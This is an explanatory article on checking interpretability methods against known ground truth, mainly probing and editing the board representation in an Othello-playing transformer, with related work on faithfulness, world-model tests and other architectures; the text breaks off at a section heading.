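# Testing Interpretability Where the Truth Is Known: Board Games, Modular Arithmetic and Simulated Physics

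## What a world with known rules lets researchers check

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody writes down what those numbers do together. Interpretability researchers try to work that out after training. A *readout* is any statement that one of their methods produces about a network's internals, whether modest (these numbers encode the position on a board) or ambitious (this network adds by the following algorithm).

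Readouts are hard to check. Suppose a researcher concludes that a language model represents, in its middle layers, whether a speaker is being honest. Nobody has an independent record of what the model represents, and people disagree about what honesty is. One line of research avoids at least the second problem by studying networks trained on artificial worlds such as Othello, chess, simulated planets, or modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Because people wrote the rules of these worlds, an ordinary program can compute the correct state at any moment. This gives researchers *ground truth*, a correct answer that does not depend on the network. They can then check separately whether a readout is *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what the network represents or computes, and whether it is *true*, meaning that it matches the actual state or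 rules of the world.

### One disc on an Othello board

The best-known case is *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small network on Othello. Two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the mover's own, and the trapped discs turn over. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White then has one disc left, on E4, and can reply only at C4, C6 or E6.

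The network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and like them it predicts the next item in a sequence. Each item is one of the 60 squares where players can place discs. Li and colleagues gave the network only lists of moves, without the board, the colours or the rules. After "C5" alone, a good network should favour C4, C6 and E6.

The network computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, as it turns its input into a prediction. For each move in the sequence, it carries a vector of 512 numbers through eight layers, and each layer adds its output to the vector. This running total is called the *residual stream*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the shared channel through which a transformer's parts exchange information. The residual stream is the obvious place to look for a representation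 of the board, if the network has one.

Researchers usually examine a network's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from them, such as whether D5 is empty, black or white. They run many games through the network, record the activations after each move, and get the correct labels from an ordinary Othello program. If the probe does well on new games, the activations contain the information. A *linear* probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. More elaborate probes can do some computing of their own, which makes it harder to credit their success to the network. In 2022 Li and colleagues needed the more elaborate kind. Their two-layer probes misread as few as 1.7% of squares, while their linear probes always misread at least 20%. That difference depended on the labels. When squares are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white,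 a linear probe gets about 99% right on the same network, according to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026).

A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. To test this, researchers make an *edit*, changing the activations until the probe's output for D5 switches from black to white. They then let the network finish its computation and look at the predicted moves. On a board with D5 white, White's legal replies would be B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5, so C6 should disappear from the predictions and three new squares should appear. This is a good test because no real game reaches that position, so a network that had only memorised games would have no stored answer to use. The network was using the information if its predictions change to match the edited board, and was not if they stay the same.

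*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts from earlier philosophical work three conditions that activations must meet to count as representing a fact. First, the activations must carry information about the fact, which a probe tests. Second, the network must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Third, misrepresentation must be possible, so a researcher who plants the wrong information should be able to make the network err in a predictable way, as with the white disc on D5.

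### Why two good checks do not add up to a third

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even when a network predicts very well and a readout of it is entirely faithful, the readout may not describe the world. Their way of setting out the problem is useful well beyond their own examples.

They write *f* for the phenomenon, treated as the true function from inputs to outcomes. Training produces a model *h\** that approximates *f*. Applying an explanation method *E* to the model produces an explanation *g\** = *E*(*h\**), which approximates *h\**. In Othello, *f* maps a list of moves to the legal next moves, *h\** is the trained network, and *g\** might be the claim that the middle layers represent the board and the later layers use that representation to pick out legal moves.

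Researchers can assess each link. Reliability is how well the model's outputs match the phenomenon's outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. But a scientist usually wants a claim about the structure of *f*, meaning its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, and neither assessment uses that structure.

An explanation can be faithful to an imperfect model without being true of the phenomenon the model predicts. Some networks diagnosed chest X-rays partly from the markers showing left and right, and their explanations were faithful even though the markers are not part of the disease. Oh and Jin describe a more interesting case, in which two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input. One works inside as the phenomenon does, and the other reaches the same outputs in a different way. Both are perfectly reliable, and each has a perfectly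 faithful explanation. A scientist who has one of these models cannot tell which it is, even if she knows that the model is reliable and its explanation faithful. If she has the matching model, her belief about the world is true, but reliability and faithfulness would have equally supported a false belief if she had the other, so they cannot be what justifies her belief.

Real networks can behave identically but work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw visually identical pictures of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's whole behaviour. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred one of the networks over many generations, picking images they liked with no target in mind. The researchers trained the other in the standard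 way to copy the result. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and a single weight can control the height of the mouth. In the trained network, the symmetry emerges only at the output, and changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that make no sense. A handful of pictures is limited evidence for claims about large models, but the argument depends only on such pairs existing.

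In the simplest networks, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same output through different internal representations. If two layers multiply their input by matrices *W*₁ and then *W*₂, one can insert any invertible matrix *A* and its inverse between them, since *W*₂*W*₁ = (*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*A W*₁). This changes the hidden layer but not the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) follows such networks along a continuous path of solutions, on which the internal representations drift without affecting behaviour.

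One proposed solution is to build causal assumptions into the model by allowing only architectures whose parts connect as the phenomenon's parts do. A faithful explanation of the model would then describe real structure. Oh and Jin accept this but raise two objections. First, the restriction is itself a claim about the phenomenon, and it comes from whoever chose the architecture, not from reliability or faithfulness. Second, the restriction only applies down to a certain level of detail. An engineer could force an Othello network to compute the board first and derive the moves from it, which would rule out many shortcuts. But two perfect predictors could still differ in how they work out the flips. Specifying every detail by hand would prevent this, but it would also leave nothing to discover.

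The logic seems right, but it leaves open how often training produces a model whose structure matches its target's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks generalise to the extent that they pick up structure in the world through their training data. If so, training might usually produce a matching model. But Oh and Jin, following the philosopher Emily Sullivan, hold that machine learning models ordinarily track a target through a structure unlike the target's own. Argument alone can't settle this disagreement; researchers need cases where the structure of *f* is already known. Oh and Jin themselves list evidence from such cases among the outside premises that could support a structural claim.

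### Faithful, true, both or neither

Researchers use the word "faithful" in two senses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its steps match the model's internal steps. An explanation that gives a value *s*ᵢ for each layer *i* is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that these values agree with the model's activations *x*ᵢ at those layers. In a world with known rules, the behavioural sense is nearly useless, because a rulebook such as Othello's gives nearly the same outputs as any near-perfect network, whatever the network computes internally.

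Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, stress that an explanation can be more or less faithful and that its faithfulness depends on the data, so a readout that holds for ordinary games may fail on unusual ones. They doubt that layers are the right units for comparing an explanation with a model, since a network can spread one step over several layers. They would compare the two component by component, within a stated tolerance.

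A close match to a model's behaviour can still be a poor guide to the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. This stand-in captured 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. Against the real costs, the network had an *R*² of 0.87 (1 is perfect) and the stand-in 0.67. A linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78, so it gave a better linear account of the costs than the stand-in did. This example concerns only behavioural faithfulness, but the argument about the chain applies to both kinds.

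Faithfulness and truth can each hold or fail, which gives four outcomes. Take D5 after Black has opened at C5, when the disc there is in fact black:

| Readout | D5 in the network | D5 according to the probe | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and true | black | black | The network has computed the flip, and the probe picks it up |
| Faithful and false | white | white | The network has missed the flip, and the probe exposes the error |
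| Unfaithful and true | white | black | The network has missed the flip, but the probe computes it from traces of the move C5 |
| Unfaithful and false | black | white | The network has computed the flip, but a badly trained probe misreads it |

A probe's accuracy score compares its output with the real board, so a true readout counts as correct whether or not it is faithful to the network's internal state. The network's moves can help identify unfaithful readouts. If the network represents D5 as white when it is really black, it should propose B5, D3 or F5, all of them illegal on the real board. Those errors would show that a probe reading D5 as black is unfaithful.

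### Outputs, states and mechanism

A network, too, can match the world in more than one way. The weakest match is *correct outputs*. After Li and colleagues trained their network on 20 million random games, its top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. That alone does not show that the network has a model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up each sequence of moves in a table.

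*Correct states* are a stronger match, in which the activations carry the facts that determine what can happen next. In Othello, these facts are the position and whose turn it is. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require that a simple function, such as a linear probe, can map the activations to a description of the world. To exclude trivial successes, they also require that the same kind of function does not work on the raw input or the output. Probing for whether D5 is occupied fails the input condition, because a weighted sum over the list of moves already gives the answer. The colour of D5 is worth probing for because it depends on the flips.

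The strongest match is the *same mechanism*, where the network reaches its outputs by steps that correspond to the world's own. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the Othello network follows a procedure much like a human player's, updating the board and then finding the legal moves on it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg read the evidence as more mixed, with a real board representation working alongside brittle rules of thumb. Even if the network represented every board state correctly, that would not show that it used the same mechanism, because a player turns discs over one move at a time, while a transformer might rebuild the whole board from the full list of moves at every turn. Oh and Jin treat the claims scientists want to make as claims about mechanism.

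### Ground truth about the world and about the network

Games and simulators supply ground truth about the world by design, but a test of faithfulness needs ground truth about the network, which they do not supply. Although researchers can inspect every weight and repeat every computation exactly, Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that complete knowledge of the arithmetic does not amount to knowing the algorithm.

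Researchers can get that knowledge either by planting a mechanism in a network, then seeing whether their tools find it, or by reverse-engineering a small network completely. An answer from reverse engineering is only as reliable as the analysis behind it. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of mechanism have an objective ground truth. They recount how one team explained networks trained on group operations (a generalisation of addition), a second team found that explanation incomplete and offered another, and a third found both incomplete. So in Othello, researchers can check directly whether a decoded board is true, but they have to infer its faithfulness from edits and from the network's mistakes.

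The distinction matters for *microscope AI*, a proposal Evan Hubinger described in 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, his interpretation of the thinking of one of the field's founders. Developers would train a model to predict data, then study its internals to find out what it had learned. People, or some other process informed by those insights, would act in the world instead of the AI system. Applied to Google Translate, this would mean gaining access to the system's implicit knowledge of language, rather than only its translations. Olah conceded that such microscopes would probably not be competitive with AI agents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also describes a scientific use for microscope AI, discovering unfamiliar patterns in large data sets.

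An auditor who wants to know whether a model has learned something dangerous needs only a readout that is faithful to the model. Someone using a model as a microscope to study the world needs a readout that is true of the world, often about mechanism, in a field where nobody knows the answer. *Position: Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) asks researchers who make claims about mechanism to state them in a falsifiable form and to account for rival mechanisms that would fit the same data. In Othello, researchers can also compare the decoded board with the real one, square by square.

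## Decoding and editing the board inside an Othello network

Li and colleagues trained Othello networks on two kinds of games. The *championship* games, about 140,000 of them, came from two online collections of matches between people who were trying to win. The *synthetic* games were the 20 million random ones generated by a program. Random games are useful because they contain no strategy to learn. Every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction gives each the same probability, and a network only has to determine which moves are legal. A network that predicts expert moves also has to account for the players' strategy.

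The network trained on synthetic games almost never ranked an illegal move first. The one trained on championship games did so 5.17% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The championship network had far fewer games to learn from, so the players' strategy may not be the only reason it made more errors than the synthetic one. To check that the synthetic network was not just repeating games it had seen, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves (the others are D6, E3 and F4). This cut a quarter of the tree of possible games. They trained a new network on 20 million of the remaining games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%. Memorised sequences cannot explain that, so they looked for a representation of the board inside the network.

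### Sixty-four probes

They trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify each square as black, white or empty. They trained a separate set of probes after each of the eight layers, and repeated this on an untrained network of the same design. With two-layer probes, the error on the synthetic network fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. The error after the seventh layer of the untrained network was 26.2%.

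The probe's 26.2% error rate on the untrained network is below the 47% it would get by always answering "empty". Random weights scramble the list of moves without destroying it, so a probe can still infer a good deal about the board from it. The untrained network is therefore the better baseline, and the drop from 26.2% to 1.7% measures what training added.

Training the network barely improved the accuracy of linear probes, whose best error was 26.7% on the untrained network and 20.4% on the one trained on synthetic games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, but that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way".

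The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the two-layer probe, and not the network, computed the board. The untrained baseline is partial evidence against this, because the same kind of probe could not work out the board when given the same moves in scrambled form. But the trained network might still have done only part of the computation, with the probe completing it.

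John Hewitt and Percy Liang had proposed a check for overpowered probes in 2019, in work on language. In a *control task*, researchers give each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurs, and train the probe to predict it. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. A trustworthy probe does well on the real task and badly on the control task. Simple probes usually pass this check more easily, which is one reason the failure of the linear probes mattered.

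### Mine and theirs

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the network that Li and colleagues had trained and relabelled each square as mine, theirs or empty, from the point of view of the player about to move. With the old black and white labels, linear probes levelled off at about 75% accuracy. With the new labels, they reached 90.9% at the earliest layer tested and 99.6% near the end of the network, slightly better than the best two-layer probe on the old labels (98.7%).

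For example, in a game that opens with Black at C5, the disc on D5 turns black. White moves next, so D5 is "theirs". If White replies at C4, the disc on D4 turns white and D5 stays black, but D5 is now "mine" because it is Black's turn. Relative labels look clumsy to a person watching the board, but they suit a network that has to predict moves for both sides. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players when it is stated in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

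A linear probe cannot convert one labelling into the other. Let *m* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* × *p* = +1 and white when *m* × *p* = −1. Suppose the activations carry *m* and *p*, and a linear probe computes *am* + *bp* + *k* and classifies the disc as black when the result is positive. The result must be positive when *m* and *p* are equal, and adding the two cases where they are gives 2*k* > 0. It must be negative when they differ, and adding those two cases gives 2*k* < 0. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A two-layer probe can compute the product, so it can recover the colour.

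On this account, the original probes did some of the computing themselves, as suspected, but only the last and easiest step, turning ownership into colour. The activations already encoded the flips, which are the hard part.

Other evidence suggests that the relative labels, mine and yours, are close to how the network represents the board. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a sequence. Nanda and colleagues found heads that draw only on the current player's moves, or only on the opponent's, so the color they draw on alternates as the turn changes. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello networks and found the same linear code and the same kinds of heads. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes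 on chess-playing networks also worked for mine and yours but not for white and black.

Li and colleagues correctly found that a linear probe fails to read disc colour from this network, but the network still represents the board in a simple form. A probe's result depends on the network, the type of probe and the researcher's choice of labels, and here the probe failed because of the labels. In Othello the right labels seem obvious once someone suggests them, and researchers can check them against the real board. When nobody knows which variables a network uses, a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing.

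### How much the moves give away

The 99% figure can also be misleading because part of the task is easy. The list of moves already shows which squares are occupied, and Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy after the network's first attention step. An average over all 64 squares combines this easy distinction with the hard one of who owns each disc after all the flips.

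In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that anyone could reach from a declared set of simple inputs, without the computation in question. The *ceiling* is the best score anyone could reach from everything the network received. The distance between them is the *headroom*. For a numerical target *T* and simple inputs *O*, the floor is the share of the variation in *T* that *O* can account for, 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*), and the ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of *O*. The normalised score is then

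*U* = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A *U* of 1 means the probe recovers everything the full input could reveal, and 0 means it does no better than the simple inputs. *U* can be negative because a network may have discarded information that the simple inputs contain.

For Othello, Garg uses accuracy as the score. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the list of moves determines the board. For the floor, Garg used three sets of features, none of which simulates flips. The smallest contains only the move number and the square's position. The next adds whether a player placed a disc on the square in the last four moves, which player did, and how far the square is from the latest move. The richest adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if discs were never flipped. The gap between this last floor and the ceiling is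 exactly what the flips contribute.

| Features behind the floor | Floor, black/white | Headroom recovered by linear probe | Floor, mine/theirs | Headroom recovered by linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear black/white probe scored 0.74. That is above the 0.46 expected from guessing but below the 0.80 scored by the richest baseline, which predicts the board from a record of who placed each disc. As a fraction of the headroom between that baseline and a perfect score, the probe's result is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30, so it is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine/theirs probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom (the rounded figures give slightly more).

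*U* could be negative even if the network had added useful information about the flips, provided it had also dropped the placement record. Garg tested this by giving a linear probe both the placement features and the activations. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white labels but raised it by 0.18 for mine and theirs.

Garg's two-layer probe for black and white scored 89%, recovering only 45% of the headroom. This may not count against the original result, because Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than Li and colleagues, whose probe scored 98.3%. If the same floor applies to their data, that score recovers about 90% of the headroom, and their best linear score, 79.6%, is right at the floor.

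The choice of floor remains a judgement. Garg notes that features which approximated the flips by rules of thumb would raise the floor and lower *U*. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) provide a rougher version of that test in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*. They trained a new Othello network and fitted linear probes both to its activations and to the raw list of moves. A linear probe on the moves can learn, for example, that a disc has probably turned over if the opponent later played nearby. This probe eliminated 79.2% of the errors made by always guessing a square's most common state, and the probe on the network eliminated 97.5%. Taking the first figure as the floor in Garg's formula gives a *U* of 0.88, so *U* stays high even when the floor includes some statistical hints of flips.

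### Changing a disc

A high *U* shows that the network has computed the effect of the flips, but not that its predicted moves depend on the result. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations in the following steps.

They gave the network a partial game and chose one disc whose colour they wanted to change. At a chosen layer they took the activations *x* for the latest move and measured how far the probe's output was from the altered board *B′*. They then held the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations to shrink that distance, repeating the step

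*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B′*)/∂*x*,

where *p* is the probe, *L* its error and α the step size. This is the procedure that normally trains a probe, turned around so that it changes the activations. When the probe reported the altered board, they let the network compute its next layer.

Editing the activations after a single layer was not enough, because the next layer's attention heads could still draw on the activations for earlier moves, which described the original board. In one example, an edit changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but the sixth layer changed it back. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit after every layer up to the last, which prevented these reversals. This worked best when they started at the fourth layer. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg later compared the residual stream to scratch paper on which several layers write the board and several layers read it,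 so controlling the board may require edits in more than one place.

They tested the edits on 2,000 cases, half with altered boards that legal play could reach and half with boards that it could not. If the altered board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. In the earlier example, switching D5 from black to white leaves White with five legal moves: B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. An edited network whose top five were C4, C6, D3, E6 and F5 would score two errors, for including C6 and leaving out B5.

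Without edits, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered boards that could be reached in play and 2.59 against the unreachable ones. Editing reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. The predicted and correct sets of moves are the same size, so each wrong move included means a right one left out, and any imperfect prediction has at least two errors. At least 94% of the edited predictions were therefore perfect for the reachable boards, and at least 97% for the unreachable boards, where memorised games could not have helped.

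Li and colleagues also used edits to explain individual predictions. They took the network's top move, edited each disc on the board in turn, and recorded how much the move's probability dropped. In the synthetic network, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other discs mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

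The linear encoding made editing much simpler. To change a square from "theirs" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer, with no repeated adjustment. This averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without an edit. They also erased discs, which Li and colleagues had not tried, by adding the "empty" direction. This averaged 0.02 errors.

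The network also has a linear direction for whether the latest move flipped a disc. Subtracting this direction should make the network predict moves as if the flip had not happened. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network may use its record of the latest flips to work out the board. Editing the board representation directly gave much better control.

### Where in the network an edit works

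Hazineh and colleagues tested which layers use the network's representation of the board. They picked two possible next moves, gave the network the second move, and then changed the activations at a single layer to match the board that the first move would have produced. If the network used the board at that layer, its predictions should resemble those that follow the first move. Over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, even though linear probes decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy, as high as in any other layer.

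Small networks showed the same split between decoding the board and editing it. A network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could decode the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of deeper ones, with roughly 90% accuracy, but editing that board did not steer the predictions. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full eight-layer one.

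The structure of a transformer helps explain such a result. Information that an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. By the final layers, the network has already used the board to find the legal moves, so the board can still be decoded even though no later step uses it. A one-layer network has hardly any later steps that could use it.

Brodjian and colleagues confirmed this with a more thorough comparison of three editing methods on their own eight-layer network. The first repeated the gradient method. The second calculated the smallest change to the activations that would change a linear probe's output to the new board, and applied it at a single layer. The third used an *inverse map*, a small network trained to do the reverse of a probe by predicting the activations that normally accompany a given board. Its output replaced the original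 activations entirely. They scored each edit from −1, where predictions still match the original board, to +1, where they match the new one, counting only squares whose legality the edit should change. Unedited predictions scored −0.93, and the three methods scored +0.83, +0.82 and +0.81. A score of +0.82 means the predictions were about ten times closer to the new board than to the old one.

Both one-layer methods worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth on. The gradient method succeeded only when it began before the sixth. Brodjian and colleagues interpret this as a bottleneck, up to which the network gathers information from earlier moves and after which it works out the legal moves without using the history again. This would explain why a single edit can be enough, although Li and colleagues had expected one-layer edits to fail. If the edit is made just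 after the network last uses the history, later layers don't bring back information from earlier moves that could undo it.

The three methods did equally well on boards that play could reach and boards it could not, as Li and colleagues had found. Li and colleagues measured only which moves the network ranked highest. By a stricter measure, which covers the whole set of predicted probabilities, the edits in the newer study removed between 62% and 72% of the error. The edited network usually picks the right moves but does not give them quite the right probabilities.

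### Other architectures

Nearly all of this work used small networks of one design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on Othello, including T5, Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of synthetic games, each model's top-ranked move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When games were scarce, starting from a model pretrained on language often made performance worse. The models were weaker at producing two moves in a row, with error rates of 2.8% to 6.2% even with all the data.

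Yuan and Søgaard used a different method to support their claim about what these models contain. They learned a mapping from one model's activations to another's and measured how well the two matched afterwards. The similarity scores ranged from 69% to 97%, which they describe as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes.

That seems too strong. The study compares networks with each other, not with a real board. Two networks that read the same moves might agree because both retain those moves, or because both make the same mistakes. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, their top move on synthetic games was illegal 24% to 38% of the time, so their agreement did not reflect a reliable grasp of the rules. The study does show that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves. The replications by Hazineh and colleagues and by Brodjian and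 colleagues are better evidence that a network carries and uses a correct board, because both groups trained new networks, then decoded and edited the boards inside them.

### What an edit settles

A successful edit on Othello supports the fairly strong conclusion that the network, at that layer, uses the activations in the way the probe's labels imply. This is evidence that the readout is faithful, which accuracy alone could not give. It also meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's condition that misrepresentation must be possible.

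The probe might have missed a second copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* tested this after the fifth layer, where linear probes were 99.4% accurate. After the probe's directions for a square were removed from the activations, a new probe trained on what remained was 33% accurate, no better than chance. This rules out a second linear copy at that layer, but not a nonlinear one.

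A successful edit shows that the board representation influences the network's predictions, but not that every prediction depends on it. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the full board first became correct with the layer where the legal moves did. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this grew more common towards the end of the game. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Yet edits to the board still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network runs several procedures in parallel.

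An edit also doesn't establish the form of the code. A set of linear probes treats the board as 192 unrelated directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried a more structured probe. It learns one vector *r* for each square, one vector *f* for each state (mine, theirs or empty), and a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix *B*. The score for a state on a square is *r*ᵀ*Bf*, so *B* in effect records the state of each square. To edit a square, they swap its old state vector for the new one inside *B* and translate the change back into activations.

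This probe matched the 99% accuracy of the linear ones with 57.5% as many parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same size cut their accuracy to 85%, so the reduction reflects real regularities. The vectors for the squares also followed the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board, well above the share in two control probes, one trained on random codes instead of the network's activations and the other on randomly coloured boards.

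Edits with the new probe and with ordinary linear probes both produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The linear probes describe the activations as a list of separate directions, while the new probe describes them as combinations of squares and states, and the edit results do not distinguish between these descriptions. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself computes with tensor products, or that it stores squares and states separately. They also tried a range of strengths for every edit in every test position, so their near-zero errors show that a suitable strength exists for each case. Finding a single strength that works throughout would be harder.

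The strength of an edit also matters because training shapes a network's behaviour only for the activations that ordinary inputs produce. A large edit can push activations outside that range, where the network's behaviour may be poor evidence of how it normally works. The output might change just because the edit was so large, or stay the same because the later layers can't use the resulting activations. *MetaOthello* (2026), which repeated the vector-addition edits, notes that applying them at every layer gives the strongest control but "may over-intervene".

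The Othello edits probably did more than disturb the network, because a disturbed network would not be expected to produce exactly the legal moves of the altered board in more than nine cases out of ten. The test is weaker when the expected result is less specific. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* edits a chess network along a direction for pins, in which a piece cannot move without exposing its king. The edit changed the network's evaluation of positions, which is easy to take for confirmation, but two controls, one of them a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the case that the change was about pins.

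Failed edits are harder to interpret. The edit may have come after the network had finished using the information, as in the last layers of the Othello networks. The network may never use the information, or may use it through directions that the probe did not find. The edit may also have pushed the activations out of their normal range. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports that edits along a probe's gradient did not work in a language model. It lists a nonlinear code, an out-of-range edit and an incomplete probe among the possible explanations, but does not test them.

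A different editing method can sometimes narrow these down. Brodjian and colleagues point out that a failed edit along a probe's directions shows only that those directions give no control. In a simulated world of moving discs, such edits failed for the discs' positions, but the inverse map produced the right next image when given the same positions. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) compares editing with linear probes to editing with sparse autoencoders in a chess-playing transformer. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A failed edit is poor evidence that a network does not use the information a probe can read, unless several methods fail in the layers where that information should matter.

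## Whether the Othello network treats identical positions alike

Two games of Othello can reach the same position by different sequences of moves. If Black opens at C5, White replies at C6 and Black plays D6, the board ends up the same as if Black had played D6 first and C5 second. Either way, White can play only at C4 or E6. The order of the earlier moves doesn't affect which moves are legal next, so a network that follows the rules should allow the same continuations after both sequences.

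Even if a probe can decode the board from the network's activations, the network may not treat identical positions alike. Its later layers might still use information about move order that the probe ignores. A probe that reads 99% of squares correctly would also get all 64 right only about half the time if its errors were independent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised tests that compare which continuations a network allows after different move sequences, without examining its internals.

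### Same state, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues describe a world as a *deterministic finite automaton*, a set of states and a rule that fixes the next state after each possible move. In Othello, a state is a position plus the player to move. A network *recovers* the automaton if, after every legal sequence, the continuations it can produce are exactly the legal ones. Trained networks give every move a nonzero probability, so the researchers count a continuation as accepted only if each of its moves gets a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01.

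A network that always identified the legal next moves exactly would recover the automaton, but one that nearly always picks a legal move may be far from recovering it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Connect-4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will predict a legal move in more than 99% of states.

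A game with two columns that hold three discs each is small enough to work through the tests by hand. The state is the number of discs in each column. The sequences 1-2 and 2-1 both lead to (1, 1), while 1-1 leads to (2, 0). Both columns are still open in both states, so distinguishing them requires looking two moves ahead. Playing column 1 twice is legal from (1, 1) but not from (2, 0), where that column has room for only one more disc.

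The *compression* test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two sequences that reach the same state, such as 1-2 and 2-1. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 complete continuations from the network after one sequence, and the pair passes only if every move in them also clears the threshold after the other sequence.

The *distinction* test compares two different states, such as (1, 1) and (2, 0), using the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not the second. *Recall* is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after a sequence leading to the first state and rejects after a sequence leading to the second. *Precision* is the share of the network's own distinctions between the two sequences that match the rules.

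The random program passes the compression test because it accepts every continuation of every sequence, but its recall is zero. A program that had memorised particular games could have the opposite problem, accepting a continuation after 1-2 but rejecting it after 2-1.

A third test uses *detours*. The network plays a whole game, but at each step there is a fixed chance that the researchers replace its move with another legal one. The replacement is either random or, in the adversarial version, the legal move the network ranks lowest. A network that keeps track of the state should still be able to make legal moves after these replacements.

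### Othello games and taxi rides

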